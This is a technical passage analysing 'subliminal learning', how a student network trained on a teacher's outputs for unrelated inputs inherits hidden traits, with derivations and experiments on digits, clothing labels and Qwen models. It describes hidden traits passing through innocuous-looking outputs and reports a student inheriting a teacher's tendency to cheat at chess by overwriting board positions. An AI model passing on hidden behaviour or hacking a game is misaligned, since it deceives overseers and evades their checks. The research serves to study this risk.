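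Now suppose the teacher's loss is ½(w₂ − w₁ − 0.2)², where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. The teacher at (0.2, 0.4) has a loss of zero. Moving to (0.2, 0) brings the student closer to the teacher but raises the student's loss from 0.02 to 0.08. A gradient step on this loss would have lowered w₁ and raised w₂ by the same amount, so the teacher's delta, which raises w₁, is not such a step. A teacher could end up there if other training data had pushed w₁ up.

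Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the second conclusion for a network with two separate output layers on top of shared layers. One output layer classifies handwritten digits. The other is an auxiliary head, a set of extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher takes one gradient step on a single labelled digit, and the student then takes one step to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on a noise image. To first order, the student's digit logits on the teacher's image change by

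−ηγMMᵀg

Here g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit logits. M is the Jacobian of the digit outputs on the teacher's image times the transpose of the Jacobian of the auxiliary outputs on the noise image. For this network, the general formula gives a change of −ηγ‖Mᵀg‖² in the student's loss on the labelled digit.

Li, Ying and colleagues then let the teacher take many steps on many images. This adds two terms to the change in the student's logits, one from the Jacobian changing as the weights move and one from the teacher's training on other images. They treat both as noise that averages out over time, but don't prove that it does.

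The other images are less of a problem when the teacher takes a single step on its whole dataset, because the formula for R then applies to the average loss over the dataset, and ‖Jτ‖² already includes the effects of one image on another. The guarantee doesn't extend to each image separately, so the student can get worse on some images while its average loss falls.

### When the teacher's outputs reveal nothing

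The theorem's one exception is when Jτ = 0, so the delta has no first-order effect on the public outputs and the inner product is zero. In the two-weight example, this happens if the teacher's delta is (0, 0.4). The teacher's public output then equals the student's, so the student doesn't move.

In a non-linear network, a delta with Jτ = 0 can still change the public outputs through curvature, and the student will then take a step. For squared error, the exact inner product of this step with the delta is η(Jτ) · (f(θ₀ + τ) − f(θ₀)), which is zero because Jτ = 0. The student therefore moves at right angles to the delta, so its distance from the teacher in weight space increases.

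Brockers and colleagues describe this exception as having measure zero, which means that a delta in a random direction would almost never satisfy Jτ = 0 exactly. But training does not produce deltas in random directions. For example, if a developer fine-tuned only the digit output layer of the network that Li, Ying and colleagues analyse, the auxiliary outputs would not change, and a student trained to match them would learn nothing.

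Deltas with a very small Jτ are a more common problem. The theorem applies to them, but it sets no lower limit on ‖Jτ‖², so the guaranteed movement can be too small to matter. We have to measure how much of a real delta the public outputs reveal.

### Premises that practice breaks

Distillation in practice departs from the theorem in several ways:

- The student takes many steps, and its Jacobian changes as it moves. Kitkana and Arora point out that the theory does not guarantee alignment at any weights after the shared start.
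- The teacher's delta comes from long training, so it may be too large for the Taylor expansion and is rarely a single gradient step on the teacher's loss.
- Most developers use Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately. The inner product is then no longer a squared length and can be negative.
- With LoRA, the guarantee holds if the teacher trained the same add-on from the same starting values, because the add-on's entries then take the place of the weights. It doesn't hold in general if the teacher trained all its weights.
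- In many experiments the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt, so the teacher has no delta.
- Developers may filter the teacher's replies or sample only its most likely tokens. The sampled tokens then no longer average to the teacher's probabilities. Chen and colleagues avoided the second problem by sampling from the full vocabulary without sharpening the probabilities.
- Teacher and student may not have a shared start. Tang and colleagues observed transfer between such models, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because a shared start is only a sufficient condition, but the theorem cannot explain it.

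The argument partly extends to a teacher with a system prompt. If some small delta would change the public outputs in the same way as the prompt, the student's first step has a positive inner product with that delta. But many deltas may do this, and the theorem does not determine which one the student will resemble on other inputs.

Liu, Dong and colleagues instead define a direction from the difference between the model's responses with the biased prompt and with neutral prompts. They split each training step's effect along this direction into a signal, residual fluctuations and an error. The signal is the sample's preference for the trait multiplied by a nonnegative factor. The error includes the effects of the optimizer, the changing Jacobian and the higher-order terms. Their theorem guarantees movement toward the trait if the total signal exceeds the combined total of the fluctuations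 and error, but it does not show when this condition holds.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found transfer with Adam and LoRA in three language models, but none with full fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent didn't produce transfer either, although it reached a similarly low training loss. Full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent are the two conditions closest to the theorem's premises, so these failures seemed particularly hard to reconcile with the theorem.

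Other experiments suggest that the training settings or the choice of teacher caused these failures. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher with a vector added to its activations passed on its trait under full fine-tuning, and also under plain gradient descent after a search for suitable settings. Tang and colleagues used full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together in the small model Pythia-160M and still observed transfer, but plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The failures would not have refuted the theorem anyway, because it guarantees the direction of the student's first step, not that the student will move far enough to change its favourite animal.

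## How much of the teacher's delta its outputs reveal

The first step of gradient descent moves the student partly along the teacher's delta, but training takes many steps. If the Jacobian J on the public inputs stayed fixed throughout training, the student would end up with the part of the delta that changes the public outputs and none of the rest.

### The linearized student at the end of training

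Write δₖ for the student's delta after k steps. In the linearized model, the teacher's public outputs differ from the student's by J(τ − δₖ), so gradient descent on the squared error gives

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + ηJᵀJ(τ − δₖ)

Subtracting both sides from τ shows that every step multiplies the remaining gap by the same matrix:

τ − δₖ₊₁ = (I − ηJᵀJ)(τ − δₖ)

The student starts with δ₀ = 0, so the gap is τ at first and (I − ηJᵀJ)ᵏτ after k steps. The student's delta is therefore

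δₖ = [I − (I − ηJᵀJ)ᵏ]τ

This formula acts separately on each component of τ along the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, the directions in weight space that this matrix only rescales. After k steps, the student has recovered a share 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the teacher's component along a direction with eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalue measures how strongly the public outputs respond to movement in that direction. If the learning rate η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the share approaches 1 for every positive λ. If λ is zero, the share stays at zero however long training lasts.

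In the two-weight example, the only public input has gradient (1, 0), so the student never recovers the second entry of the delta (0.2, 0.4). Suppose the developer adds a public input with gradient (0, 0.1) and keeps the learning rate at 1. The eigenvalue for the second weight rises from 0 to 0.01, and the student recovers half of the 0.4 in 69 steps and 99 percent in 459. The teacher's output on the new input differs from the student's initial output by only 0.04, but a long enough training run recovers the whole second entry from that difference.

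In the limit, the student's delta is the visible part of τ, which is the projection of τ onto the span of the gradients of the public outputs. In the linearized model, this is the shortest weight change that reproduces the teacher's public outputs. Gradient descent finds it because it moves the weights only within that span, and no other change in the span reproduces those outputs.

Chen and colleagues derive the same formula for language models, with the Fisher matrix F in place of JᵀJ. To test it, they trained a Qwen2.5-7B student to recover the teacher's trait vector from soft labels on 500 number sequences. After 10,000 steps, the student had recovered 99 percent of the teacher's vector in the directions with the largest eigenvalues and 77 percent in those with the smallest. Its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the vector the formula predicted. The formula slightly overestimated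 how fast the student would recover the directions with small eigenvalues, probably because F changes during training.

### When more training makes recovery worse

Hard labels add error because the student also fits the randomness in the teacher's sampled tokens. With N independent tokens, the sampling error that the student eventually fits along a direction has variance 1/(Nλ). For 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.01 where λ is 1 and 0.1 where λ is 0.01. Training recovers the easily detected directions first, with little error, and later adds directions in which the error may be larger than the signal.

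Chen and colleagues measured the squared error in each group of directions relative to the teacher's component there, so a student that never moved would have an error of 1. With 500 sequences, a student trained on hard labels reached its lowest error at step 100. By step 1,000 its error had risen to 2.76, higher than if it had never been trained. With more data, the error reached its minimum later, at step 190 with 1,000 sequences and step 880 with 8,000.

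Drawing several replies to each of 500 fixed prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, so the extra data mainly averaged out sampling error and was not needed to reveal more of the vector. But this student had only 3,584 numbers to learn, and the training data included the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each token position. A student that trains all its weights has far more directions to recover, and Chen and colleagues say their analysis has yet to be tested on such a student.

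### What the public inputs cannot detect

The null space of J contains every weight change that leaves all the public outputs unchanged to first order. In the two-weight example, it contains every change to the second weight alone. The delta's component in the null space may control how the teacher behaves on other inputs, but the student cannot learn that component.

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proves a projection result for exactly linear classifiers, which choose between two labels using a weighted sum of the input's d entries. The student starts with all weights at zero and learns from the teacher's probabilities on n random inputs. If n is at least d, the student's weights converge to the teacher's. If n is smaller, they converge to the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the inputs, which is the set of all their weighted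 sums. In this model the gradient on an input is the input itself, so the span contains exactly the directions that the public inputs can detect.

Phuong and Lampert also extended the result to linear networks with several layers, which end up close to the projection if they start near zero. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) shows that training changes a linear student's weights only within the span of the inputs, whatever weights it starts from. If the student and teacher both start at θ₀, the student therefore ends at θ₀ plus the visible part of τ.

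A student that recovers the teacher's weights also recovers facts that no pattern in the public data would suggest. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorized datasets, including purely random ones, and students learned from the teachers' probabilities on part of the data. The students did well, and in some cases perfectly, on examples that the teachers had memorized but the students had never seen. For non-linear networks, accuracy jumped once there was enough information to identify the teacher.

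Adding public inputs does not always reveal the whole delta, even when n ≥ d. That threshold holds because Phuong and Lampert assume that the inputs vary in every direction, so each new one reveals something that the earlier ones did not. Real inputs may not vary this much. In the two-weight example, a thousand inputs with gradients (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on reveal no more than the first. Adding inputs never shrinks the visible part of τ, but it enlarges that part only if the new gradients overlap with what is still missing.

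### Which inputs and outputs reveal more

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) tested how the choice of public inputs affects transfer. Students with a shared start were trained on noise images to match only the auxiliary outputs of a digit classifier. Madl varied the noise in 54 ways, for example by changing its average brightness or smoothness. Before training each student, Madl computed its coverage, the cosine of the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's delta.

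Coverage predicted the student's accuracy on digits, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The raw value of τᵀJᵀJτ, which determines the sign of the first step's inner product with the delta, had a correlation of only −0.10. This is partly because images with a high average brightness produce large gradients that share one dominant direction, so the student takes a large step that recovers little of the delta. How closely the student fitted the auxiliary outputs was also uninformative, with a correlation of −0.13. We would expect this from the null space, because a student can match those outputs perfectly and still miss most of the delta.

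Even the best noise had low coverage. For noise without its smooth components, coverage was 0.056, so the first step was about 87 degrees away from the delta. From this value, Madl predicted 81.5 percent accuracy before training any student on this noise, and the actual accuracy was 82.5 percent. A student can still recover the delta well after a poorly aligned first step because later steps restore the directions with smaller eigenvalues. In the two-weight example with both public inputs, the first step has a cosine of only 0.46 with the delta, but the student eventually recovers all of it. However, the strong correlation comes from small networks, and Madl did not find coverage reliable in pretrained language models.

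Li, Ying and colleagues varied both the inputs and the number of auxiliary outputs in a similar digit experiment. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of outputs grew from 1 to 10 and then levelled off. Their explanation is that a public input with h auxiliary outputs can reveal at most h combinations of the features in the last hidden layer. But other inputs can reveal other combinations, so even a single output could, in principle, reveal much of the delta if the student saw enough images.

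The student also learned more from noise images than from real digit images, even though the hidden behaviour was digit recognition. Li, Ying and colleagues suggest that digit images activate too few directions in the network, so training on them hardly affects the task outputs. This explains why the student learned little or nothing from constant images, but it is less convincing for digits, because the teacher's delta consists of gradients on digit images. Uneven eigenvalues may matter more, since digit images have much in common and a few shared directions could dominate the early training steps.

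The type of public input also mattered in Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher preferred cats, and its students named the cat their favourite animal in 90.8 percent of answers after learning from number sequences, 63.1 percent after random gibberish and 34.3 percent after replies to medical questions. A model without the bias named the cat in 3.2 percent of answers. This ordering fits the idea that varied inputs reveal more of a delta, but Li, Ying and colleagues did not compute gradients for these prompts. The teacher's replies also differed in other ways, such as how much choice it had over each token.

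### Measuring how much of a hidden behaviour is visible

The length of the visible part does not determine how much of a hidden behaviour the student acquires, because the behaviour may depend mainly on what is missing. Zhang and Chen therefore define a cross-task susceptibility, χ. They first reconstruct as much of the teacher's delta as the public outputs allow:

τ_pub = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹Jτ

With ε close to zero, this is the visible part. The small constant ε, typically 10⁻⁶, stabilizes the calculation by suppressing directions that the public outputs barely detect. Susceptibility is then

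χ = (g · τ_pub) ÷ (g · τ)

where g is the gradient of the hidden task's objective at the shared start. To first order, χ is the change in the hidden behaviour that the visible part produces, as a share of the change that the whole delta produces.

The table applies the definition to the two-weight example with the single public input. The teacher's delta is (0.2, 0.4) and the visible part is (0.2, 0), so the visible part is 45 percent as long as the delta in every row.

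| Hidden output | Change in teacher | Change in student | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| w₂ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| w₂ − w₁ | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |

Susceptibility can be negative, as in the last row, and adding public inputs can lower it as well as raise it.

Because ε is so small, χ describes what a very long training run could recover. A direction with eigenvalue 0.01 counts almost fully toward τ_pub, but 100 steps at learning rate 1 would recover only 63 percent of it.

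### Digits in public, clothing in secret

To test whether χ predicts transfer, Zhang and Chen trained small networks to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with ten outputs for digits and ten for clothing. They made the teacher by training a copy further on both datasets, with the labels of trousers and sandals swapped and the digit labels still correct. The student started from the same network as the teacher and trained only on 5,000 digit images, learning to match only the teacher's ten digit outputs.

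They then counted how often each network labeled trousers as sandals or sandals as trousers. The original network almost never confused the two. The transmission is the student's rate divided by the teacher's, so it is 1 if the student makes the swap as often as the teacher does.

Two small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, had almost zero susceptibility and transmission. A narrow perceptron with one fully connected hidden layer of four units had a transmission of 0.41 ± 0.16. Its susceptibility was 0.11 when Zhang and Chen calculated J from 16 digit images and 0.45 ± 0.17 when they used all 5,000. A simulated quantum network gave the most extreme result, with a susceptibility of 0.95 on all the images and a transmission of 0.95.

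The two estimates for the perceptron show that the number of public inputs matters but is not enough. Sixteen images with ten outputs each give J only 160 rows, so they can reveal at most 160 independent directions in a network with 3,240 weights. The full set gives 50,000 rows, far more than there are weights, yet more than half of the hidden behaviour remained invisible. The visible part had 56 percent of the delta's length.

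Some of this null space follows from the design of the network. Fifty of the perceptron's weights feed only the clothing outputs, so changing them doesn't affect the digit outputs on any image. A teacher could learn the whole swap by exchanging the weights of its trouser and sandal outputs. Other directions are in the null space because of the images used. Digit images are blank near the edges, so the outputs on them don't reveal which edge pixel's weights changed, though pictures of clothing often use those pixels.

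The same reasoning may explain the results for the convolutional networks. The smaller one has 390 weights, of which 170 feed only the clothing outputs and only the 50 in the filter affect both tasks. Zhang and Chen suggest more generally that ordinary networks can separate tasks by activating different units for each. Transmission declined as they made the perceptron wider, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

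The agreement between 0.45 and 0.41 is too little evidence to show that χ predicts how much transfer will occur. Both figures come from only five runs and have large standard errors, and they measure different things. Susceptibility predicts a small change in an objective, while transmission counts labels that have actually changed. The evidence does support using χ to tell networks with almost no transfer from those with a lot.

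Auxiliary outputs revealed much more of the delta. In a perceptron with 128 hidden units, a student that matched six auxiliary outputs on 102,400 noise images had a susceptibility of 0.93, and the visible part of the delta was 97 percent as long as the whole. Experiments with auxiliary outputs therefore show what happens when almost the whole delta is visible, and they provide little evidence about a student that learns from a teacher's ordinary outputs on an unrelated task.

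### Disentanglement and hidden transfer

A student can learn nothing from a teacher whose delta is ideal for merging. Under the task arithmetic property of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, a delta doesn't change the network's outputs on inputs outside its own task. If all the public inputs lie outside that task, the fine-tuned teacher gives exactly the same public outputs as the starting network. A student that begins as the starting network then has zero loss and zero gradient, so its weights never change. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental finding, but it doesn't depend on the linear approximation.

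If a student picks up a hidden behaviour from a fine-tuned teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, the teacher's delta was not perfectly disentangled from those inputs. But an entangled delta does not guarantee that the student will pick up the behaviour, because the part of the delta that affects those outputs may have no effect on the behaviour.

Merging and distillation both involve the quantity ‖Jτ‖². If another task's inputs are the public inputs, the average squared change that some merging methods penalize is ‖Jτ‖² divided by the number of inputs, and the student's first step has an inner product of η‖Jτ‖² with the delta. The output changes that a developer sees as interference when merging are therefore the signal that a student learns from in distillation.

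Pretrained networks can merge well and still pass on hidden behaviours. Part of the explanation is that the disentanglement error counts only changed labels. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* interprets an error of zero as merging without interference. That is reasonable for a classifier's accuracy, but a student trained on logits or probabilities can learn from much smaller changes in the outputs.

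Suppose a network assigns two labels logits of 8 and 2, and a delta from another task changes these to 7.9 and 2.1. The predicted label stays the same, so the disentanglement error is zero. But a student trained to match the new logits starts with a squared-error loss of 0.01, which training reduces. With a fixed Jacobian and enough steps, the student recovers the whole visible part of the delta, however small the logit shift. Halving the delta would halve both the logit shift and the visible part, so the student would still recover the same share.

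Hard labels make such a shift much harder to use. In this example, the probability of the less likely label rises only from 0.25 to 0.30 percent. The student would need about 10,000 independent sampled labels for the average signal in its first step along the delta to match the sampling noise. A delta that is nearly disentangled from the public inputs therefore offers some protection if the student sees only sampled text, but much less if it sees the teacher's full probabilities.

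The clothing experiment probably contains a real case of this. The teacher kept training on correctly labelled digits, so its digit predictions should have changed little, and a label-based measure would have shown little interference. Yet students of the narrow perceptron acquired about two fifths of the teacher's tendency to confuse trousers with sandals. A developer would have to compare the teacher's logits on a set of public inputs with those of the starting network to find out whether a delta can send a signal through those inputs.

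## Whether moving toward the teacher changes behaviour on other inputs

A student can move closer to its teacher's weights and still behave less like the teacher on some inputs. In the two-weight example, for instance, the teacher's delta is (0.2, 0.4), but the student moves by only (0.2, 0) because the second weight has no effect on the public output.

Suppose the teacher's delta came from one gradient step on two task inputs, A and B. The gradient of the output is (−1, 1) on A and (2, 1) on B. Both outputs start at 0 and both targets are 1, so the teacher's loss, which is half the sum of the squared errors, starts at 1. The step adds the two gradients, each weighted by its input's error, and multiplies the sum by the learning rate. Both errors are 1, so the sum is (−1, 1) + (2, 1) = (1, 2), and a learning rate of 0.2 gives the delta (0.2, 0.4).

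| Network | Weights | Output on A | Output on B | Loss | Distance from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.447 |
| Teacher | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Student | (0.2, 0) | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| Perfect solution | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.632 |

The student's loss falls from 1 to 0.90, in line with the theorem. But its output on A falls to −0.2, while the teacher's rises to 0.2. More training on the public input can't correct this. If a hidden behaviour depends on inputs like A, the student can get worse at it while its total loss improves.

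The error arises because the student recovers only the first entry of what A and B each contributed to the delta. A contributed (−0.2, 0.2), and B contributed (0.4, 0.2). In the teacher, A's contribution raises the output on A by 0.4, and B's lowers it by 0.2. In the student, A's contribution raises that output by only 0.2, and B's lowers it by 0.4.

Distance from the teacher is also a poor measure of performance. In the last row of the table, the weights (0, 1) solve both tasks perfectly, yet they are farther from the teacher than the untrained student is. To predict a change in behaviour, we have to compare the direction of the student's movement with the directions that affect that behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses a related idea to identify a student's acquired traits using only its LoRA update, which is compared with directions for individual words in the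 original model.

### The cross-task kernel

According to a formula from Li, Ying and colleagues, a student's digit logits change by −ηγMMᵀg when it matches its teacher's auxiliary outputs. In their network, the shared hidden layers (the backbone) turn an input x into a list of features g(x). Two output layers then turn these features into digit logits, W_z g(x), and auxiliary outputs, W_h g(x). The derivation has four steps and uses the Jacobians of the digit logits and the auxiliary outputs, written J_z and J_h.

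1. The student takes a step to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on a noise image u. For squared error, the step is δ = ηJ_h(u)ᵀe, where e is the teacher's auxiliary outputs minus the student's.
2. To first order, this step changes the student's logits on a digit image o by J_z(o)δ = ηMe, where M = J_z(o)J_h(u)ᵀ.
3. If both networks started at θ₀ and the teacher took a single step on o with learning rate γ, then τ = −γJ_z(o)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit logits. The difference in auxiliary outputs is therefore e ≈ J_h(u)τ = −γMᵀg.
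4. Substituting this into step 2 gives a change in the digit logits of −ηγMMᵀg.

The matrix M is the cross-task kernel. Its entries are inner products of gradients, as in the neural tangent kernel. M has one row for each digit logit and one column for each auxiliary output.

The teacher's step on the digit image changed its auxiliary outputs through Mᵀ, and the student's step changes its digit logits through M. The chained kernel MMᵀ is positive semi-definite, because for any vector v, vᵀMMᵀv is the squared length of Mᵀv and so is never negative. Setting v = g shows that, to first order, the student's loss on the digit image cannot rise. If the student and teacher had started from different weights, their kernels would differ and this guarantee would be lost. Their auxiliary outputs would also have differed before the teacher's training, which would add an unrelated term to the student's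 step.

In the two-weight example, the public output has a kernel value of −1 with the output on A and 2 with the output on B, so the rows of the chained kernel are (1, −2) and (−2, 4). Multiplying this matrix by the two initial errors, (1, 1), and by the teacher's learning rate gives (−0.2, 0.4), which are the changes in the table. The diagonal entries, 1 and 4, can't be negative, so a teacher trained only on A would have raised the student's output on A. With both examples, that output falls because of the −2, which is the effect of one training example on the other.

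A similar failure can occur on a single image when there are several labels. Suppose three labels are equally likely at the start and the first is correct, so −g is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). If the only auxiliary output has kernel values of 1, 2 and −1 with the three logits, the student's step changes the logits in those proportions. The loss falls because the correct logit rises more than the average logit. But the second label's logit rises twice as much as the correct one, so the student predicts the wrong label. Li, Ying and colleagues are right that a shared start aligns the student's step with the teacher's objective, but this alignment does not guarantee correct answers.

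### The digit experiments

The kernel shows how the signal reaches the digit logits. Changing the auxiliary output layer does not affect the digit logits, and changing the digit output layer does not affect the auxiliary outputs, so only the backbone's weights contribute to M:

M = W_z K_g W_hᵀ, where K_g = J_g(o)J_g(u)ᵀ

Here J_g is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the backbone's weights. To test this, Li, Ying and colleagues trained a teacher network with one hidden layer of 100 units to classify handwritten digits with 96.4 percent accuracy. Students then learned to match the teacher's 20 auxiliary outputs on noise images. The experiment follows one by Cloud and colleagues. Anthropic compares that experiment to an older distillation result, in which a student that never saw the digit 3 learned to recognize it from a teacher's outputs on the other digits.

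| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.37% |
| Shared start, all layers free to change | 75.16% |
| Shared start, both output layers frozen | 73.11% |
| Shared start, backbone frozen | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |

The student with frozen output layers did nearly as well as the student without frozen layers, so changes in the backbone are enough for transfer. The frozen-backbone result is less informative because the student's digit logits depend only on the backbone and the digit output layer. Neither changed, so its accuracy had to match the untrained student's exactly.

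Li, Ying and colleagues call a shared start a strict prerequisite because the student with different starting weights stayed at chance accuracy, but their derivation shows only that it is sufficient. Changing the starting weights also replaced the digit output layer, which the student never trains. Even a student that recovered all the teacher's features would fail if a random output layer turned them into labels. Brockers and colleagues confirmed this by replacing only that layer, and accuracy stayed at chance however many auxiliary outputs the student matched. The failure in the table therefore doesn't show whether the hidden layers also need a shared start.

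Transferring digit recognition requires the student to change how its features respond to different images, and a constant shift in the hidden units is not enough. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* froze the weight matrices of a similar network and trained only the biases, the constants added to each unit. The student stayed close to 10 percent accuracy, although training all the weights on just three auxiliary outputs can give more than 50 percent.

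### How many outputs and which inputs

The formula for the chained kernel contains the matrix W_hᵀW_h, whose rank is at most the number of auxiliary outputs. Li, Ying and colleagues call this limit a bottleneck, but it applies to each noise image separately, so more images can make up for having few outputs.

Brockers and colleagues reached 82.9 percent accuracy with only one auxiliary output by using enough noise images, although adding still more images eventually made the student worse. Li, Ying and colleagues' students levelled off at about the same accuracy with many outputs, although the two groups used different networks. With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, adding outputs never raised accuracy much above 29 percent. Outputs and images can therefore partly compensate for each other, but too few images remain a problem even with thousands of outputs.

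Li, Ying and colleagues also tried digit images with shuffled pixels, and the student learned even less from them than from real digits. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that noise works best because it changes the features in more directions. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the images varying in as many directions as before, and shuffling each image differently makes them more like noise. If the explanation were right, the student should have learned at least as much from the shuffled digits as from the real ones.

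Overlap with the teacher's gradients probably matters too, because K_g depends on both the digit image and the public input. The best input also depends on the network. Brockers and colleagues used smoothly varying noise for convolutional students, because independent noise at each pixel does not reliably activate the convolutional filters.

### A preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B

In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, the teacher had a preference for cats, and each student trained on 10,000 of its replies to one kind of prompt. The preference transferred best through number sequences (90.8 percent), less through gibberish and least through medical questions (34.3 percent). Training on number sequences from a teacher without the preference left the rate at 2.9 percent, so fine-tuning on numbers did not by itself cause the preference.

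The researchers attribute the differences to how varied the prompts were, but several other things differed as well:

- The medical prompts came from a list of only 30 questions, so the student saw the same few questions hundreds of times each. Numbers and gibberish gave far more distinct prompts. The lower rate could reflect repetition instead of the medical subject matter.
- For gibberish and medical questions, the filter rejected replies that contained "cat" or "cats" but not words such as "kitten" or "feline". The teacher's instructions were to imbue its answers with love for the animal, so some replies may have revealed the preference openly. The true hidden transfer in these two conditions could be lower than the figures suggest.
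- The format of the training prompts may matter more than their variety. Nief and colleagues found that small changes to the text around the training examples could alter the effect dramatically. Removing the standard chat formatting from fine-tuning eliminated it.

These results also do not test the derivation directly, because the teacher's preference came from a system prompt and not from a delta. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that adding one fixed vector (a steering vector) to the model's activations has nearly the same effect as the prompt, and that the student learns a similar vector. The kernel argument could then apply with the vector's entries in place of the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that when such a vector was added directly to teachers, the gradients on their data correlated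 with the vector.

### Does a large vocabulary make transfer lossless?

A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, but its last hidden layer has only a few thousand features. Li, Ying and colleagues therefore argue that the bottleneck disappears. They reason that WᵀW is approximately a multiple of the identity matrix when the vocabulary layer W has far more rows than columns, so the layer acts as a "lossless pass-through filter" for complex traits.

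This argument treats the rows of W as independent random draws. A trained vocabulary layer can have full rank and still respond much more strongly to some combinations of features than to others. The student would then recover the combinations that produce weak responses slowly, or fail to recover them because of sampling noise.

The argument also leaves out the softmax. When the student learns from probabilities, the relevant matrix is WᵀΛW rather than WᵀW, where Λ is the matrix of token probabilities that also appears in the Fisher matrix. A token with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to Λ, and in number sequences only a few tokens are plausible at any position. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained some students on probabilities restricted to the 29 tokens that occur in valid number sequences, so the rank of Λ was at most 28 at each position.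 Other positions can reveal other combinations of features, as extra noise images do for digits, but vocabulary size alone is a poor guide to how much the student learns.

If part of the teacher's delta doesn't change the last hidden layer on any of the public inputs, even a perfect vocabulary layer could not reveal that part.

The poorly aligned first steps that Chen and colleagues found in language models are also evidence against lossless transfer. They largely corrected such a step by multiplying it by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which undoes the unequal strengthening of different directions. This correction would have made no difference if the whole path from the vector to the probabilities treated all directions equally. The experiment does not show how much of the distortion comes from the vocabulary layer and how much from the layers before it.

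Another experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues suggests a simpler reason why preferences transfer so well, which is that they take very little information to convey. Instead of training a Qwen student on text, they trained it to match a random selection of the 3,584 features in the teacher's last hidden layer. With 500 features, the student named the cat in about 88 percent of answers, compared with 90.1 percent for the teacher. With only two to five features, it still did so in 50 to 63 percent. A preference can therefore pass through a very narrow channel, and its transfer does not show that the channel would carry anything more complex.

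### Skills and conditional behaviours

Besides preferences, experiments have transferred digit recognition and the swapped labels for trousers and sandals. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether unrelated text could also transmit things that a language model cannot simply be told to do. Their most demanding task was to predict the outputs of a neural network that turns four numbers into four others. The network has 420 random weights, so the student could not have learned the rule during pretraining.

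The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher on 50,000 examples of the task. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed every example that contained digits or words from the task's prompt, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, filtered in the same way. On new task inputs, the student's answers explained 38 percent of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. The best linear formula explained only 27 percent, so the student had learned part of the non-linear rule.

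The student learned much less from sampled text. It still gave four numbers in the correct format every time, which the original model almost never did, but its answers explained none of the variation. Evidently, a student can learn a simple change in format despite sampling noise that prevents it from learning the rule. The students that learned from probabilities showed similar but weaker effects with two other random networks.

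The table compares this task with the other three in the study. The chess task measures how often the model tries to cheat by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board positions.

| What the teacher does | What the student trains on | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a random network | Word lists and answers, with probabilities | Almost no valid answers | 38% of variation explained | 92% of variation explained |
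| Counts letters in a text | Sampled answers to instructions | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct | 95.2% correct |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Numbers, with probabilities | – | 23.5% of such prompts | 95.5% of such prompts |
| Cheats at chess | Numbers, with probabilities | 10.9% of games | 58.3% of games | Nearly all games |

The French result shows that a student can learn a condition as well as a behaviour. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name, and they applied the rule to female names that the teacher had not seen in training. The three students' rates of answering in French ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 percent. A student that learned only from sampled numbers reached at most 17.0 percent, and it needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

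Letter counting and cheating may be easier to transfer because the original model could already do both to some extent. The chess teacher was also created by adding a vector to the model's activations, without changing its weights, so this result concerns a tendency that one vector can produce.

The researchers tested whether such a vector could explain the skills too. They optimized a vector on labelled examples of the random-network task and added it at a single layer. It explained 39 percent of the variation, about the same as the student. But when they added 0.5 to every input, so that the inputs fell between the whole numbers used in training, the vector explained only 11 percent, while the student still explained 29 percent. The student had therefore learned something that generalizes better than the vector. Vectors added at several layers might do better, so this does not rule out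 every vector-based explanation.

### Can a student learn a specific fact?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether unrelated outputs can teach a student a specific fact it lacked, such as an invented name or password. The random-network task comes close, because the rule was arbitrary and new to the student. But a student can give roughly correct answers after learning only part of a numerical rule, while learning part of a password is no use.

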